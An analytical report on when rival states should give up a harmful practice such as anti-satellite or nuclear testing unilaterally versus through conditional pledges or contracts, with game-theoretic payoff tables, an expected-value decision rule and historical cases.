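# When to give up a harmful practice alone, and when to insist on a contract

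## Unconditional pledges, conditional pledges and contracts

Rival states and companies sometimes share a practice that harms all of them, and each continues because it fears what it would lose by stopping first. Tests of anti-satellite weapons are a clear example. In a destructive test, a state fires a missile at a satellite, usually one of its own, to show that the weapon works. The fragments can strike any spacecraft in their path, including that state's own. The United States, Russia, China and India have run such tests. According to Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), their tests have left 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. *US pledges to end anti-satellite missile tests* (2022) reports that when Russia destroyed one of its satellites in November 2021, the seven people aboard the International Space Station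 had to shelter in their return craft.

Early in 2022, the three states other than India would all have been safer if nobody tested. But each had reason to worry that if it stopped alone, its rivals would perfect a weapon it could not match. A state considering whether to stop could pledge to do so whatever the others did, pledge to stop only as long as the others did too, or keep testing and offer to negotiate a treaty. States have faced the same choice over nuclear tests, and states and companies now face it over the development of powerful AI.

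### The three instruments

An unconditional pledge is a public promise to stop a practice whatever the other parties do. The United States made one on 18 April 2022. The White House's *Fact Sheet Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022) announced the government's commitment not to conduct destructive tests of "direct-ascent" missiles, which fly straight from the Earth to their target. The government called on other nations to do the same, but its own promise did not depend on their answer.

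A conditional pledge is a promise to stop if named others, or a stated number of others, stop too. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, gave one to visiting American senators in August 1983, promising that the Soviet Union would put no anti-satellite weapon into orbit as long as other countries, including the United States, also refrained (Issraelyan, 1983, *Letter dated 25 August 1983 addressed to the Chairman of the Committee*). Two years later, with an American test approaching, the Soviet news agency Tass announced that Moscow would "consider itself free" to end the moratorium if the test went ahead. Washington replied that the announcement had little practical meaning, since the Soviets had possessed a working anti-satellite system for years (Los Angeles Times, 1985). In April 1986 the moratorium still stood and Moscow was repeating the threat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets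 Make a 'Star Wars' Threat of Own*. A condition of this kind permits a party to resume the practice but does not oblige it to.

A contract is an agreement in which each party's duty to stop depends on the others' compliance, with some means of checking or enforcing that compliance. Andropov also offered a contract in the same conversation. The Soviet draft treaty, which is among the documents of the United Nations, would have required its parties to build no new anti-satellite systems and to destroy those they had.

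The definitions rest on two distinctions that Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) draw in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for all commitments, whether by people, states or machines. A commitment is unilateral if one party can make it alone and multilateral if several must consent. It is unconditional if the party binds itself to an action outright, and conditional if the action depends on something else. Both kinds of pledge are unilateral, and a contract is multilateral. Unconditional pledges are the easiest to make because a party needs control only over its own conduct. Often it simply takes a step that is hard to reverse. Conditional pledges are harder to make, since the party must bind itself to a whole pattern of behaviour, but they can achieve more.

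The line between conditional pledges and contracts is blurry. Dafoe and colleagues cite the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which American states promise to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote once enough other states have promised the same. Conditional pledges that depend on each other in this way have the same effect as a contract.

### Two senses of "conditional"

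A promise can be conditional on what other parties do or on other facts, such as the result of a test. Dafoe and colleagues cover both with the phrase "conditional on the actions of others or events". This report needs to separate the two, though for many purposes the single phrase is harmless. From here on, "unconditional" always means "not conditional on what the other parties do". A laboratory's promise to halt an experiment if a test shows danger is unconditional in this sense, because the laboratory must then stop even if everyone else carries on.

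France made an unconditional pledge in 1974. It had been testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific, and New Zealand had brought a case against it. In June the French president's office announced that, given the stage the weapons programme had reached, France would be able to move to underground explosions after that summer's tests. The move depended on the progress of France's own programme, not on whether other nuclear powers went on testing. In December the International Court of Justice (1974), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, held that this and later statements legally bound France. The Court held that a state is bound by a promise it makes publicly and with the intention of being bound, and that no "quid pro quo" is required.

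The case also showed the weakness of conditions about facts. A French diplomatic note had said that the summer's tests would be the last in the atmosphere "in the normal course of events", and New Zealand read those words as an escape clause. The Court found that later statements by the president and the defence minister had removed any implied proviso. New Zealand's worry was still reasonable, because a condition about facts can release a party from its promise as easily as a condition about rivals can, if that party alone judges whether the facts have come about.

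### Three games

Whether an unconditional pledge can help depends on what each party most wants and most fears. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1960) argued that most international conflicts mix opposed interests with common ones, because some outcomes are worse for both sides than others, and that rivals may therefore gain from restraint. Game theorists show this mix of interests in small tables. Each table below gives one state's results, and its rival faces the same table with the roles reversed. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

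In the prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by continuing the harmful practice, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped. According to an essay in E-International Relations, an arms race has this form when each state wants to be better armed than the other, fears being worse armed, and would rather both were lightly armed than both heavily armed.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival stops | Rival continues |
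|---|---|---|
| This state stops | 4 | 0 |
| This state continues | 6 | 2 |

Each state does better by continuing, whatever the other does. It gets 6 rather than 4 if the other stops, and 2 rather than 0 if the other continues. Both therefore continue and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both stopped. If the game is played only once, an unconditional pledge to stop restrains only the state that makes it, because the rival can then get 6 by continuing. A conditional promise changes the rival's choice, as Dafoe and colleagues explain. If one state will stop if and only if the other does, the other gets 4 by stopping and 2 by continuing, so it stops.

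In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each party prefers to stop if it is sure the other will stop, and to continue otherwise.

| Assurance game | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| This state stops | 6 | 0 |
| This state continues | 4 | 2 |

Two outcomes are stable here, both stopping and both continuing, and fear of getting 0 can keep two well-meaning states in the worse one. An unconditional pledge can move both to the better outcome if the rival believes it. The pledger then has no reason to break its word, since doing so would cut its payoff from 6 to 4. But the rival has some reason to doubt the pledge, because a state that secretly meant to go on testing would also want its rival to stop, which would raise its own payoff from 2 to 4.

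Sometimes stopping is the best choice whatever the others do. Game theorists call such a choice dominant, so this case can be called dominant restraint.

| Dominant restraint | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| This state stops | 6 | 2 |
| This state continues | 4 | 0 |

An unconditional pledge costs such a state nothing, and it tells the others where the state stands.

Which table applies depends on two comparisons. While the others continue, a party compares its direct benefit from stopping (less debris of its own making, money saved) with the security it would lose. Once the others have stopped, it compares the same benefit with what it would gain by continuing alone. If the benefit is smaller in both comparisons, the party is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller in the first but larger in the second, the game is one of assurance. If it is larger in both, stopping is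 the dominant strategy. When the benefit is smaller than the security lost, the case for pledging anyway depends on the chance that others will follow.

The American pledge of 2022 not to conduct destructive anti-satellite (ASAT) tests seems to have been close to dominant restraint. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the United States had not stated an intent to field a dedicated weapon of this kind since the Cold War, and that the wording still allowed tests against simulated targets in orbit. The pledge made explicit what had been implicit American policy since 2008, according to Secure World Foundation's *SWF Applauds US Policy to Commit not to Conduct Destructive ASAT tests* (2022). The United States therefore lost little security by it, so the pledge is poor evidence that a state will give up something it badly wants.

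Rivals also don't have to negotiate with each other before making a pledge. By August 2026, 38 states had committed not to carry out debris-producing anti-satellite tests, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space*. But SpacePolicyOnline's *Space Companies Join Movement to Stop Debris-Producing ASAT Tests* points out that when the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution against such tests in December 2022, the United States was the only country that had carried one out to vote in favour. A state that has never tested gives up much less than one with a programme under way. Some states would also rather have everyone armed than everyone disarmed, which game theory calls deadlock. According to the essay in E-International Relations, the only way out is for those states to change what they value.

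### What a third party changes

Two states in a prisoner's dilemma can often restrain each other without a treaty if they interact repeatedly. Under tit-for-tat, each starts by giving up the practice and then copies the other's last move. With the numbers above, a state that breaks the truce gets 6 once and then 2 in every later round, instead of 4 in every round, so it keeps the truce unless it cares very little about the future.

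Reciprocity works less well with three states. Suppose a state gains 3 from the better weapon that testing brings, and each of the three states loses 2 from every testing programme because satellites are damaged and endangered.

| States that test | Result for each that tests | Result for each that has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Three | −3 | – |
| Two | −1 | −4 |
| One | 1 | −2 |
| None | – | 0 |

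Whatever the other two do, a state does better by 1 if it tests, so this is a prisoner's dilemma for three. Suppose two of them agree to stop, and each monitors the other. Both move from −3 to −2. The outsider moves from −3 to 1, and would drop to 0 if it joined them. The two can threaten to resume testing, but they cannot confine the debris to the outsider. If one of them resumes in order to punish the outsider, the outsider loses 2, and so does the partner that kept its word. The pair's position is worse if being without the weapon while the outsider has it does them further harm. If that harm is another 2, each of the pair ends up at −4, below the original −3, and the agreement is no longer worth having.

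The outsider can also bring a pair together. Dafoe and colleagues observe that a third player usually gives at least one pair a chance to cooperate, if only against the third. Two states may disarm towards each other to free up resources for use against a common rival, though that does little for the satellites.

One defence is a contract that binds nobody until everyone who matters has joined. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, adopted in 1996, takes effect only when every state on a list of those that had nuclear technology at the time has ratified it. Gungor (2026), in *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*, reports that 179 states have ratified it but nine on the list have not, including the United States, Russia and China, so the treaty is still not in force after thirty years. This design ensures that no state is bound by the treaty while a listed state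 remains outside it, but it also lets any listed state block the treaty.

### Contracts without an enforcer

If one company breaks a contract, the other can sue, and officials can seize the loser's property to enforce the judgment. States have no comparable authority above them. France did not even appear before the judges in 1974. If it had broken the promise they declared binding, New Zealand's next recourse would have been the UN Security Council, where France holds a veto.

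"Contract" therefore has to include agreements that the parties keep only because a breach would end them. Such an agreement lasts as long as each side expects to do better with it than without it, and the remedy for cheating is to stop complying. Treaty law includes this remedy in an article of the Vienna Convention, reproduced by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO). If one side seriously breaches a two-party treaty, the other may suspend or end it. If the treaty has more than two parties, the remaining parties may do so by unanimous agreement.

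Under the Court's 1974 reasoning, a state can bind itself in law without a treaty, so legal force does not distinguish a contract from a pledge. Pakistan's delegate nevertheless contrasted voluntary measures with binding ones in October 2026, telling a UN committee that voluntary measures in space "can neither substitute for legally binding obligations nor be made a precondition for them", as Arab News' *Pakistan calls for legally binding treaty to prevent arms race* reports. A contract, such as a treaty, differs from an unconditional pledge because it makes each side's duty depend on the other's. A party to a contract may stop complying when its rival cheats, whereas a party that has pledged without conditions has promised to continue.

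That right is useful only to a party that can detect cheating. When the United States gave its pledge, the State Department called it "verifiable and attributable by many parties" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*, 2022), and a missile strike that scatters debris is indeed hard to hide. Weapons already in orbit are harder to identify. The American air force secretary confirmed in September 2026 that his country has some, but did not disclose what they are. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026), Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation says that satellites' positions are fairly easy to observe, but their capabilities and intended uses are much harder to determine. A state could check whether its rivals were obeying a ban on destructive tests by watching the sky, but a ban on orbiting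 weapons would need some further means of inspection.

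## Weighing the security lost against the chance that others follow

A state that would lose security by stopping alone may still be right to pledge to stop if its rivals are likely enough to follow. How likely they must be depends on what the state stands to lose and gain. The rule below is this report's own simple model and uses only expected value, which is the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability.

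A state is deciding whether to give up a harmful practice, and its rivals are treated for now as a single party that either stops or continues. If everyone continues, the state's payoff is 0, which is the baseline for all other payoffs. The direct benefit (d) is what the state gains from its own stopping, whatever the others do. The security lost (L) is what it loses by stopping while the others continue. The gain from others' restraint (G) is what it gains when they stop, and the temptation (A) is the extra advantage of continuing after they have stopped. Figures in brackets are invented for illustration, with L = 6, d = 1, G = 10 and A = 3.

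| | Others stop | Others continue |
|---|---|---|
| This state stops | d + G (11) | d − L (−5) |
| This state continues | G + A (13) | 0 |

With these figures, the state does better in both columns by continuing, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. It should still pledge if the pledge itself makes the left-hand column likely enough.

### The decision rule

Let p be the chance of following, the probability that the others stop given that this state has pledged without conditions. The pledge is then worth

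p(d + G) + (1 − p)(d − L) = d + pG − (1 − p)L.

If the state continues instead, the others may still stop for their own reasons, with probability q. Continuing is therefore worth q(G + A).

Suppose first that the others will never stop unless this state does, so that q = 0 and continuing is worth nothing. The pledge is rational when d + pG − (1 − p)L is greater than 0, which rearranges to

p > (L − d) / (L + G).

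With the figures above, the threshold is 5/16, or about 0.31. The pledge is like a bet in which the state gains 11 if others follow and loses 5 if they don't. The loss is 5 because the state gives up 6 of security but gains 1 in any case. The bet has an expected value of 3 at p = 0.5 and −1.8 at p = 0.2.

The threshold depends heavily on the size of the possible loss. If L is 60 rather than 6, p must exceed 0.84, so a state that fears for its survival needs to think it very likely that others will follow before it stops first. If L stays at 6 and G rises to 100, a chance of 0.05 is enough. Two advisers who agree about how the rivals will behave can therefore disagree about the pledge because one of them has a worse loss in mind.

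Now suppose there is one chance in ten that the others will stop anyway. Continuing is then worth 0.1 × 13 = 1.3, and the pledge has to beat that figure instead of 0. The threshold becomes

p > (L − d + q(G + A)) / (L + G),

which is 6.3/16, or about 0.39. The same comparison can be written as the advantage of pledging over continuing:

d − (1 − p)L + (p − q)G − qA.

In this form, G is multiplied by p − q, the amount by which the pledge raises the chance that the others stop. If the pledge has no influence on them, p equals q and G drops out. The state should then pledge only if d is greater than the average of L and A, weighted by the chances that the others continue or stop. Here that average lies between 3 and 6 and d is only 1, so a pledge without influence is a mistake however likely the others are to stop. A government that defends a pledge by saying that its rivals are losing interest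 in the weapon has given a reason to wait, unless it also thinks the pledge would make them more likely to stop.

If d exceeds L and q = 0, the threshold falls below zero and the state needs no follower. With d = 7 and L = 6, it gains 1 even if everyone else continues. McMahan (1986) sets out an argument of this kind for nuclear disarmament by the United States alone. The premise is that a policy is superior if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely, provided that the increase in probability is not much greater than the reduction and that no other harms outweigh the benefit. The conclusion is that giving up nuclear weapons and relying on non-nuclear defence would be better than continued deterrence. In the terms used here, d is the reduction in the risk of the very bad outcome and L is the increase in the risk of the less bad one.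 The argument does not assume that any rival would disarm in return, so someone who rejects it has to dispute the sizes of these two changes in risk.

*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) describes a similar threshold in a game-theoretic model of two states that each know their own intentions but not the other's. A few states would attack in any case. The rest are "security-seekers", which would attack only because they fear that the other will strike first. Even a very small share of sure aggressors can make war certain, because the most nervous security-seekers attack in case they face an aggressor, slightly calmer ones attack in case they face a nervous one, and so on until every state attacks.

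Baliga and Sjöström then let each state publicly choose whether to mobilise, and a state that has not mobilised cannot attack. Staying unmobilised is therefore a credible, unconditional pledge. A state that makes it will live in peace with any security-seeker but will suffer badly if its rival is an aggressor. The states most averse to war take that risk if the share of aggressors is smaller than the advantage of striking first divided by what an unprepared state loses in an attack. A larger loss means aggressors must be rarer, just as a larger L raises the value that p must reach.

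### Comparing the pledge with a contract

A state can also keep the practice and offer its rivals a contract. Let c be the probability that negotiations produce a contract that holds, and k the cost of bargaining, which the state pays whether or not the talks succeed. If they fail, everyone continues. The contract is worth

c(G + d) − k.

Suppose that p = 0.5, so the pledge is worth 3, and that bargaining lowers the state's payoff by 0.5. If the talks have a 0.4 chance of success, the contract is worth 4.4 − 0.5 = 3.9 and the state should negotiate. At a chance of 0.3, it is worth 3.3 − 0.5 = 2.8 and the state should pledge. The two options are worth the same at a chance of about 0.32. A contract can therefore match a pledge that is considerably more likely to work, because the state loses 0.5 if talks fail but 5 if nobody follows its pledge.

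Even when all sides prefer a contract to carrying on, c can be less than 1, partly because of the way they bargain. In the model of Baliga and Sjöström, a state that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer does not know how much its rival wants peace, and it may gamble on a stingy offer that the rival rejects. A mediator can remove this danger by proposing an equal split that binds each side only if the other also signs.

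No procedure can guarantee agreement, however, when only one side knows how strong it is and the losses from war would be small enough. A strong state will insist on a large share. If it could get that share without any risk of war, a weak state would claim to be strong and demand the same. Suppose a rival would win a war with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, the other side thinks there is a one in five chance that it is strong, and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of what they are fighting over by going to war. Baliga and Sjöström's formula then gives a probability of war of at least 0.09, even if any treaty would be perfectly binding. Their model is about dividing territory, but limits on weapons create the same difficulty if the stronger side expects limits that preserve its lead.

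A state could also combine the two instruments by negotiating first and pledging if the talks fail. At c = 0.3, that plan is worth 0.3 × 11 + 0.7 × 3 − 0.5 = 4.9, more than either instrument alone. But this figure depends on p staying at 0.5 after failed talks and on the plan itself leaving c at 0.3. Rivals who expect a pledge if the talks fail have less reason to sign. If their payoffs are the same as this state's, they get 11 by signing and 13 by waiting for the pledge and then continuing the practice.

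### Trial pledges

A state can promise to stop for a fixed period, whatever the others do in that time, and then decide again. If this trial pledge lasts a tenth as long as the full one, and the state's losses and benefits shrink in proportion, L falls to 0.6 and d to 0.1. If the others respond by stopping for good, G is still 10, and with q = 0 the threshold is 0.5/10.6, or about 0.05.

This low figure depends on the others' restraint outlasting the trial. If they too stop only for the trial period, G falls to 1 and the threshold returns to its original 0.31 (0.5/1.6). The state then risks less than in the original case but also stands to gain less.

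Security may also not shrink in proportion to time. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two states that can add to their arsenals each period and attack at any time. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least a certain multiple of the defender's weapons. If the multiple is 1.5, both states build until they have three units each, because one more unit would give either of them only four against three, too few to win. From that level, a state could safely pause for one period while its rival kept building. After a second period it would face five against three, and the rival could win. At one unit each, pausing for even one period would let the rival win. The security lost in a short trial can therefore be much less than a tenth of L, or nearly all of it, depending on how close the rival already is to a decisive lead.

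A trial pledge is attractive because it is easy to drop, but this also makes it less persuasive, since a state with no intention of lasting restraint could make it just as easily. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. A short pledge involves little risk for anyone, so p may fall along with L. With the figures above, a full pledge at p = 0.5 is worth 3, and a trial pledge is worth as much only if its own p is at least 0.33. If shortening the pledge cuts the chance that others follow from 0.5 to 0.2, the trial is worth about 1.6. That is still a gain, but the state has given up nearly half the value of the full pledge to reduce its risk.

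Non-binding promises can still be useful, though. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), Baliga and Sjöström study an assurance game between two states, with a small chance that either is determined to arm. Without communication, both may be certain to arm. If determined armers are rare enough, exchanging non-binding messages can bring the probability of an arms race close to zero. The messages carry information because states care about different things. A fairly tough state mostly wants to know what its rival will do, so it announces that it will arm. Peaceful states and determined armers both send friendly messages to make the other state less likely to arm, but determined armers then arm anyway.

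Talk about disarming fails in a prisoner's dilemma, because each state wants the other to disarm but intends to arm itself. A trial pledge is a little more than talk, because the state does stop the practice for a while. It is most likely to work where the rivals' main problem is doubt about each other, which a few months of visible restraint might ease.

### Several rivals

If the state has more than one rival, a single p is not enough. The state needs to know the probability of each combination of followers and how much security it would lose to the rivals that don't follow.

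Suppose the state has one strong rival and two weak ones. When the state stops, it loses 4 in security if the strong rival continues and 1 for each weak rival that continues, so the total L is still 6. It gains 6 if the strong rival also stops and 2 for each weak rival that does, so the total G is 10. The state's direct benefit is still 1.

| Who follows the pledge | Value to the pledging state |
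|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 − 6 = −5 |
| Both weak rivals | 1 + 4 − 4 = 1 |
| The strong rival only | 1 + 6 − 2 = 5 |
| The strong rival and one weak one | 1 + 8 − 1 = 8 |
| All three | 1 + 10 = 11 |

Counting followers can mislead, because one strong follower is worth more than two weak ones. Many states have renounced destructive anti-satellite tests, for example, but most of them had never carried one out.

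The table assumes that each rival's restraint helps separately, but some practices do their full damage as long as a single dangerous party continues. Suppose the state loses all 6 and gains none of the 10 unless all three rivals stop, and that each follows with probability 0.7. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them follow is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34, barely above the threshold of 0.31. A fourth rival with the same probability of following would lower the chance to 0.24, and the pledge would no longer be worth making. If the rivals decide as a bloc, the chance stays at 0.7 however many there are. How much the rivals' decisions depend on one another can therefore matter as much as how likely each one is to follow.

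It also matters how many must stop before those who stop are better off. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* begins with professional ice-hockey players who went without helmets, many because they believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. *Newsweek* had predicted in 1969 that helmets would spread only through fear of injury or a compulsory rule. For a prisoner's dilemma with many parties, the paper defines k as the size of the smallest coalition that can gain by restraining itself even if everybody else carries on.

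In the earlier example of three states testing anti-satellite weapons, k was 2, but it rose to 3 when lacking the weapon harmed the pair further. An unconditional pledge that no one follows leaves a state better off only if k is 1, which happens when d exceeds L. Otherwise, the state is betting that at least k − 1 others will join it, and if the rivals differ in strength, it also matters which ones do.

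### Whether rivals answer restraint with restraint

The value of p used so far was only illustrative. Its actual value depends on how a rival's incentives change when this state stops. Economists call two sides' actions strategic complements if each side has more reason to take an action when the other is more likely to take it, and strategic substitutes if each has less reason. If arming is a strategic complement, a rival arms less when this state does, whereas if it is a substitute, the rival arms more.

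In the model above, the difference depends on L and A. Suppose the rival faces the same L and A as this state but has its own direct benefit from stopping. It weighs that benefit against L while this state continues and against A once this state has stopped. If L is larger than A, the pledge gives the rival less reason to continue, and the practice is a strategic complement.

Suppose the state does not know the rival's direct benefit, but puts a probability of 0.6 on a value below 3, 0.3 on a value between 3 and 6, and 0.1 on a value above 6. With L = 6 and A = 3, a rival with a benefit above 6 stops whatever this state does, so q = 0.1. A rival with a benefit between 3 and 6 stops only if this state has stopped, so p = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A rival with a benefit below 3 continues either way. The pledge is worth 1.4 and continuing is worth 1.3, so the state should pledge, though the margin is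 small.

If the two figures are swapped, so that L = 3 and A = 6, a rival with a benefit between 3 and 6 will stop while this state continues but carry on if this state stops, because continuing alone has become too profitable. The pledge therefore lowers the rival's chance of stopping from 0.4 to 0.1. It is worth −0.7, compared with 6.4 for continuing. The pledge is now a much worse choice than before, even though the state's own possible loss has halved.

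*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) uses a model of two states with a disputed territory to show when each case arises. Each state can accept the existing division or move to seize more. If only one moves, the other either concedes or fights, and if both move there is a conflict. Aggression is a strategic complement when conflict would do fairly little harm and moving first brings a large military advantage. A state that expects its rival to move then moves too, because it fears what it would lose by holding back. Otherwise aggression is a strategic substitute. When conflict would be ruinous, for example, a state gives way if it expects its rival to press forward, and presses forward if it expects its rival to hold back. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that confidence-building measures can improve cooperation when aggression is a complement, but that when it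 is a substitute "deterrence is key and looking weak is dangerous".

Nuclear war would be so destructive that nuclear rivals seem to belong in the second case, and Baliga and Sjöström compare the Cold War to a series of games of chicken. They cite Khrushchev's support for the Cuban revolution in 1960, which he apparently gave because he believed the United States would back down rather than risk a major war. But they note an important exception when states fear a surprise attack that leads straight to war, rather than a land grab they could choose to concede. In that situation, the great damage from conflict and a large first-mover advantage can together make the states' actions complements. Whether restraint invites exploitation therefore depends on whether the rival is mainly afraid or mainly looking for a chance to take advantage, and can't be inferred from a weapon's destructiveness alone.

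New technology can also move a conflict from one case to the other. Mobile siege cannon gave attackers an advantage in the late fifteenth century, and a new fortress design later removed it. Governments do not always notice such changes. In 1914 Germany and Britain still believed that attack had the advantage, although trench warfare had made defence dominant. A state that makes this mistake will misjudge whether a pledge makes its rival more or less likely to stop.

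### What the model leaves out

The model assumes the state knows p, but p seems very hard to measure. Experiments can show how often players follow one another, but a government has to judge one particular rival on one occasion. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) separates several sources of error. A state may be unsure what its rival wants or is capable of, may observe the rival's actions imperfectly, and may be wrong about what the rival believes. The last error is especially a problem for a pledge, because a well-meaning rival may continue the practice if it thinks the pledging state is lying.

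Past behaviour is also an uncertain guide to whether others will follow. Baliga and Sjöström recount that Britain proposed a pause in battleship building for 1913 and met a hostile response from Germany. Britain tried a similar approach in 1935, and Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35 per cent of the British one. Hitler was signing treaties he did not intend to respect, so an observer who took the agreement as a sign that Germany had become more willing to follow would have been wrong.

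A government can use the rule without knowing p exactly, by working out the threshold and then judging whether p is clearly above or below it. If the threshold is 0.31 and advisers put p anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5, the value of a full pledge could be anywhere from −1.8 to 3, so the rule gives no clear answer. A trial pledge with a threshold of 0.05 would be worthwhile across that whole range, provided its short duration did not reduce p too far.

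The model also includes only the deciding state's gains and losses. Tests in orbit endanger the satellites of countries that have no such weapons, and nuclear tests in the atmosphere spread fallout over people who had no say in them. A state that cares about these outsiders can add their benefit to d. In the original example, if stopping benefits outsiders by 5 and the state weighs this equally with its own interests, d rises from 1 to 6 and the threshold falls from 0.31 to zero. A pledge can also harm outsiders. An ally that relies on the state's weapons for protection may be less safe once the state gives them up, and its loss belongs in L.

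## The case for pledging first, without conditions

Someone who wants a state to stop first can accept the decision rule and still disagree with a cautious government about the figures. The government may have overestimated the security it would lose (L), underestimated the chance that its rivals would follow (p), or expected too much from treaty talks. Five arguments for an unconditional pledge take this form, and each depends on a condition that only some conflicts meet. Moral arguments also hold that a state can have reason to stop even when it would do better by continuing.

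### Practices that are worth little

The simplest case for pledging first is that the state has little to lose. Governments can easily overrate a weapon, because the people who build it have reason to defend it and a rival's possession of it looks like proof that it is useful. But L depends on how much worse the state would do with the next-best substitute, not on how much the weapon can do. France lost little by giving up atmospheric nuclear tests because it could test underground, and when the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, it still had nuclear ones. In the earlier example, a substitute that made up five-sixths of the lost security would cut L from 6 to 1, the same as the direct benefit (d). If the rivals would never stop first, any chance of their following would then make the pledge worthwhile.

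The case for pledging first holds only if the practice is worth little while rivals continue it, and will stay that way. A weapon that is nearly useless now but might become decisive after ten more years of testing does not qualify, unless the state could resume quickly enough to catch up.

A state can safely pledge to give up a useless weapon, but the pledge is weak evidence of its intentions, because an aggressive state would be willing to give up such a weapon too.

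### What a costly gesture reveals

A rival that doubts a state's intentions learns nothing from a gesture that any state would make. To be informative, the gesture must require a sacrifice that a peaceful state would accept and a hostile one would not. Kydd models when such a gesture exists, and *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out a version with simple payoffs. Each of two states is either peaceful or hostile, and knows its own type but not the other's.

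| | Payoff to a peaceful state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 2 | 1 |
| Only this state stops | −1 | −1 |
| Only the rival stops | 1 | 2 |
| Both continue | 0 | 0 |

A hostile state would rather exploit its rival than have both sides show restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma, while a peaceful state prefers mutual restraint, as in an assurance game. Both lose the same amount if a rival exploits them, so the peaceful state is always somewhat more willing to take the risk of stopping.

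The states play two rounds. In the first, all payoffs are multiplied by a factor α, which sets the size of the opening gesture. Each state sees the other's first move before the second round begins. Suppose each thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the other is peaceful. If there were only one round, a peaceful state would stop the harmful practice only if it thought that chance was above 0.5, so two peaceful states would both continue.

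Now suppose the first round has half the stakes of the second (α = 0.5). If a peaceful state stops, there is a 0.2 chance that its rival is also peaceful, which brings it 1 now and 2 later, and a 0.8 chance that it loses 0.5 to a hostile rival. Stopping is therefore worth 0.2 on average. Continuing is worth only 0.1, because the state might gain 0.5 from a peaceful rival now but would lose that rival's trust. For a hostile state, pretending to be peaceful so it can exploit its rival later is worth 0.1, while exploiting it immediately is worth 0.2. Peaceful states therefore stop and hostile ones continue, so each state's choice reveals its type.

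With α at 0.2, a hostile state gains more by pretending (0.28) than by exploiting its rival immediately (0.08), so the gesture doesn't show that a state is peaceful. With α at 1, a peaceful state does better by continuing (0.2) than by stopping (0), so no state makes the gesture. If the initial level of trust, t, is below one half, the gesture separates the two types under these payoffs when α is between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). This range is 0.4 to 0.67 at t = 0.2, but only 0.2 to 0.25 at t = 0.1. Kydd is right that a suitable gesture exists however little the states trust each other, but very distrustful states have to judge its size much more exactly.

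The model supports an unconditional first step, but not permanent unconditional restraint. In the second round, a peaceful state stops only if its rival stopped in the first. When Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, intermediate stakes worked best, as predicted. But players remained much less certain of each other than the model implies, and low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder.

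Real gestures are also harder to interpret than the model's. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a peaceful state may hold back from cutting its forces because doing so can expose it to attack by third parties. A rising power, meanwhile, has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to do otherwise. In the early 2000s, for example, American observers could infer little from China's cooperation, because China would have had strong incentives to cooperate even if its aims were hostile.

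Making a promise public may not make it much more credible, either. Leaders who back down from a threat look weak at home, which gives them a reason to carry it out. But a hawkish public is unlikely to punish a leader for going back on a concession. Yoder cites experiments in which leaders were punished less for breaking an assurance than for breaking a threat, or not at all. Audiences abroad may also be hard to convince. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022) reports a survey experiment in which Americans treated the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of hostility, but were sceptical of conciliatory gestures.

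A state that wants to signal peaceful intentions should therefore destroy weapons rather than promise not to use them. The best ones to destroy are those useful mainly for attack, because an aggressor needs them and a peaceful state hardly does. But Yoder notes that the leading weapons of a period are often useful for both attack and defense.

### Leading by example

A pledge can also inform rivals about the practice itself. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asks how a leader can persuade rational people to follow her voluntarily when she has an incentive to mislead them. In his model, as Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002) explain in *Leadership and Economic Theory*, the members of a team share what they produce. Each bears the full burden of their own work but receives only part of the return, so all of them work too little. One member, the leader, learns how productive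 their work will be. She wants the others to work hard however productive the work is, so they ignore her if she only tells them that it will be productive. They believe her only if she works harder than she would if everybody knew the truth.

Suppose two people split their output equally, and each unit of effort produces either 1 or 0.5 units of output. Each person's payoff is their share of the output minus half the square of their own effort. If both knew that productivity was high, each would supply 0.5 units of effort. But suppose only the leader knows, and her partner sees her effort before choosing how hard to work. Supplying 0.5 units wouldn't convince her partner that productivity was high, because she would be willing to supply that much to fool her partner even if it were low. She wouldn't supply more than about 0.60 to do so. If she supplies slightly more than that, her partner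 can conclude that productivity is high, and then supplies 0.5. Their combined payoff is about 0.80, compared with 0.75 if both had known from the start, because the leader's extra effort makes up for some of the free riding.

States can have this kind of private knowledge. One that has tested a weapon for years knows better than a newcomer whether it is worth having. The state would lose a lot by giving up a weapon that worked well, so its decision to give it up is some evidence that the weapon doesn't. This somewhat strengthens the case for giving up practices that are worth little, because a pledge may convince other states that they are wasting their money even if it reveals nothing about the pledging state's intentions.

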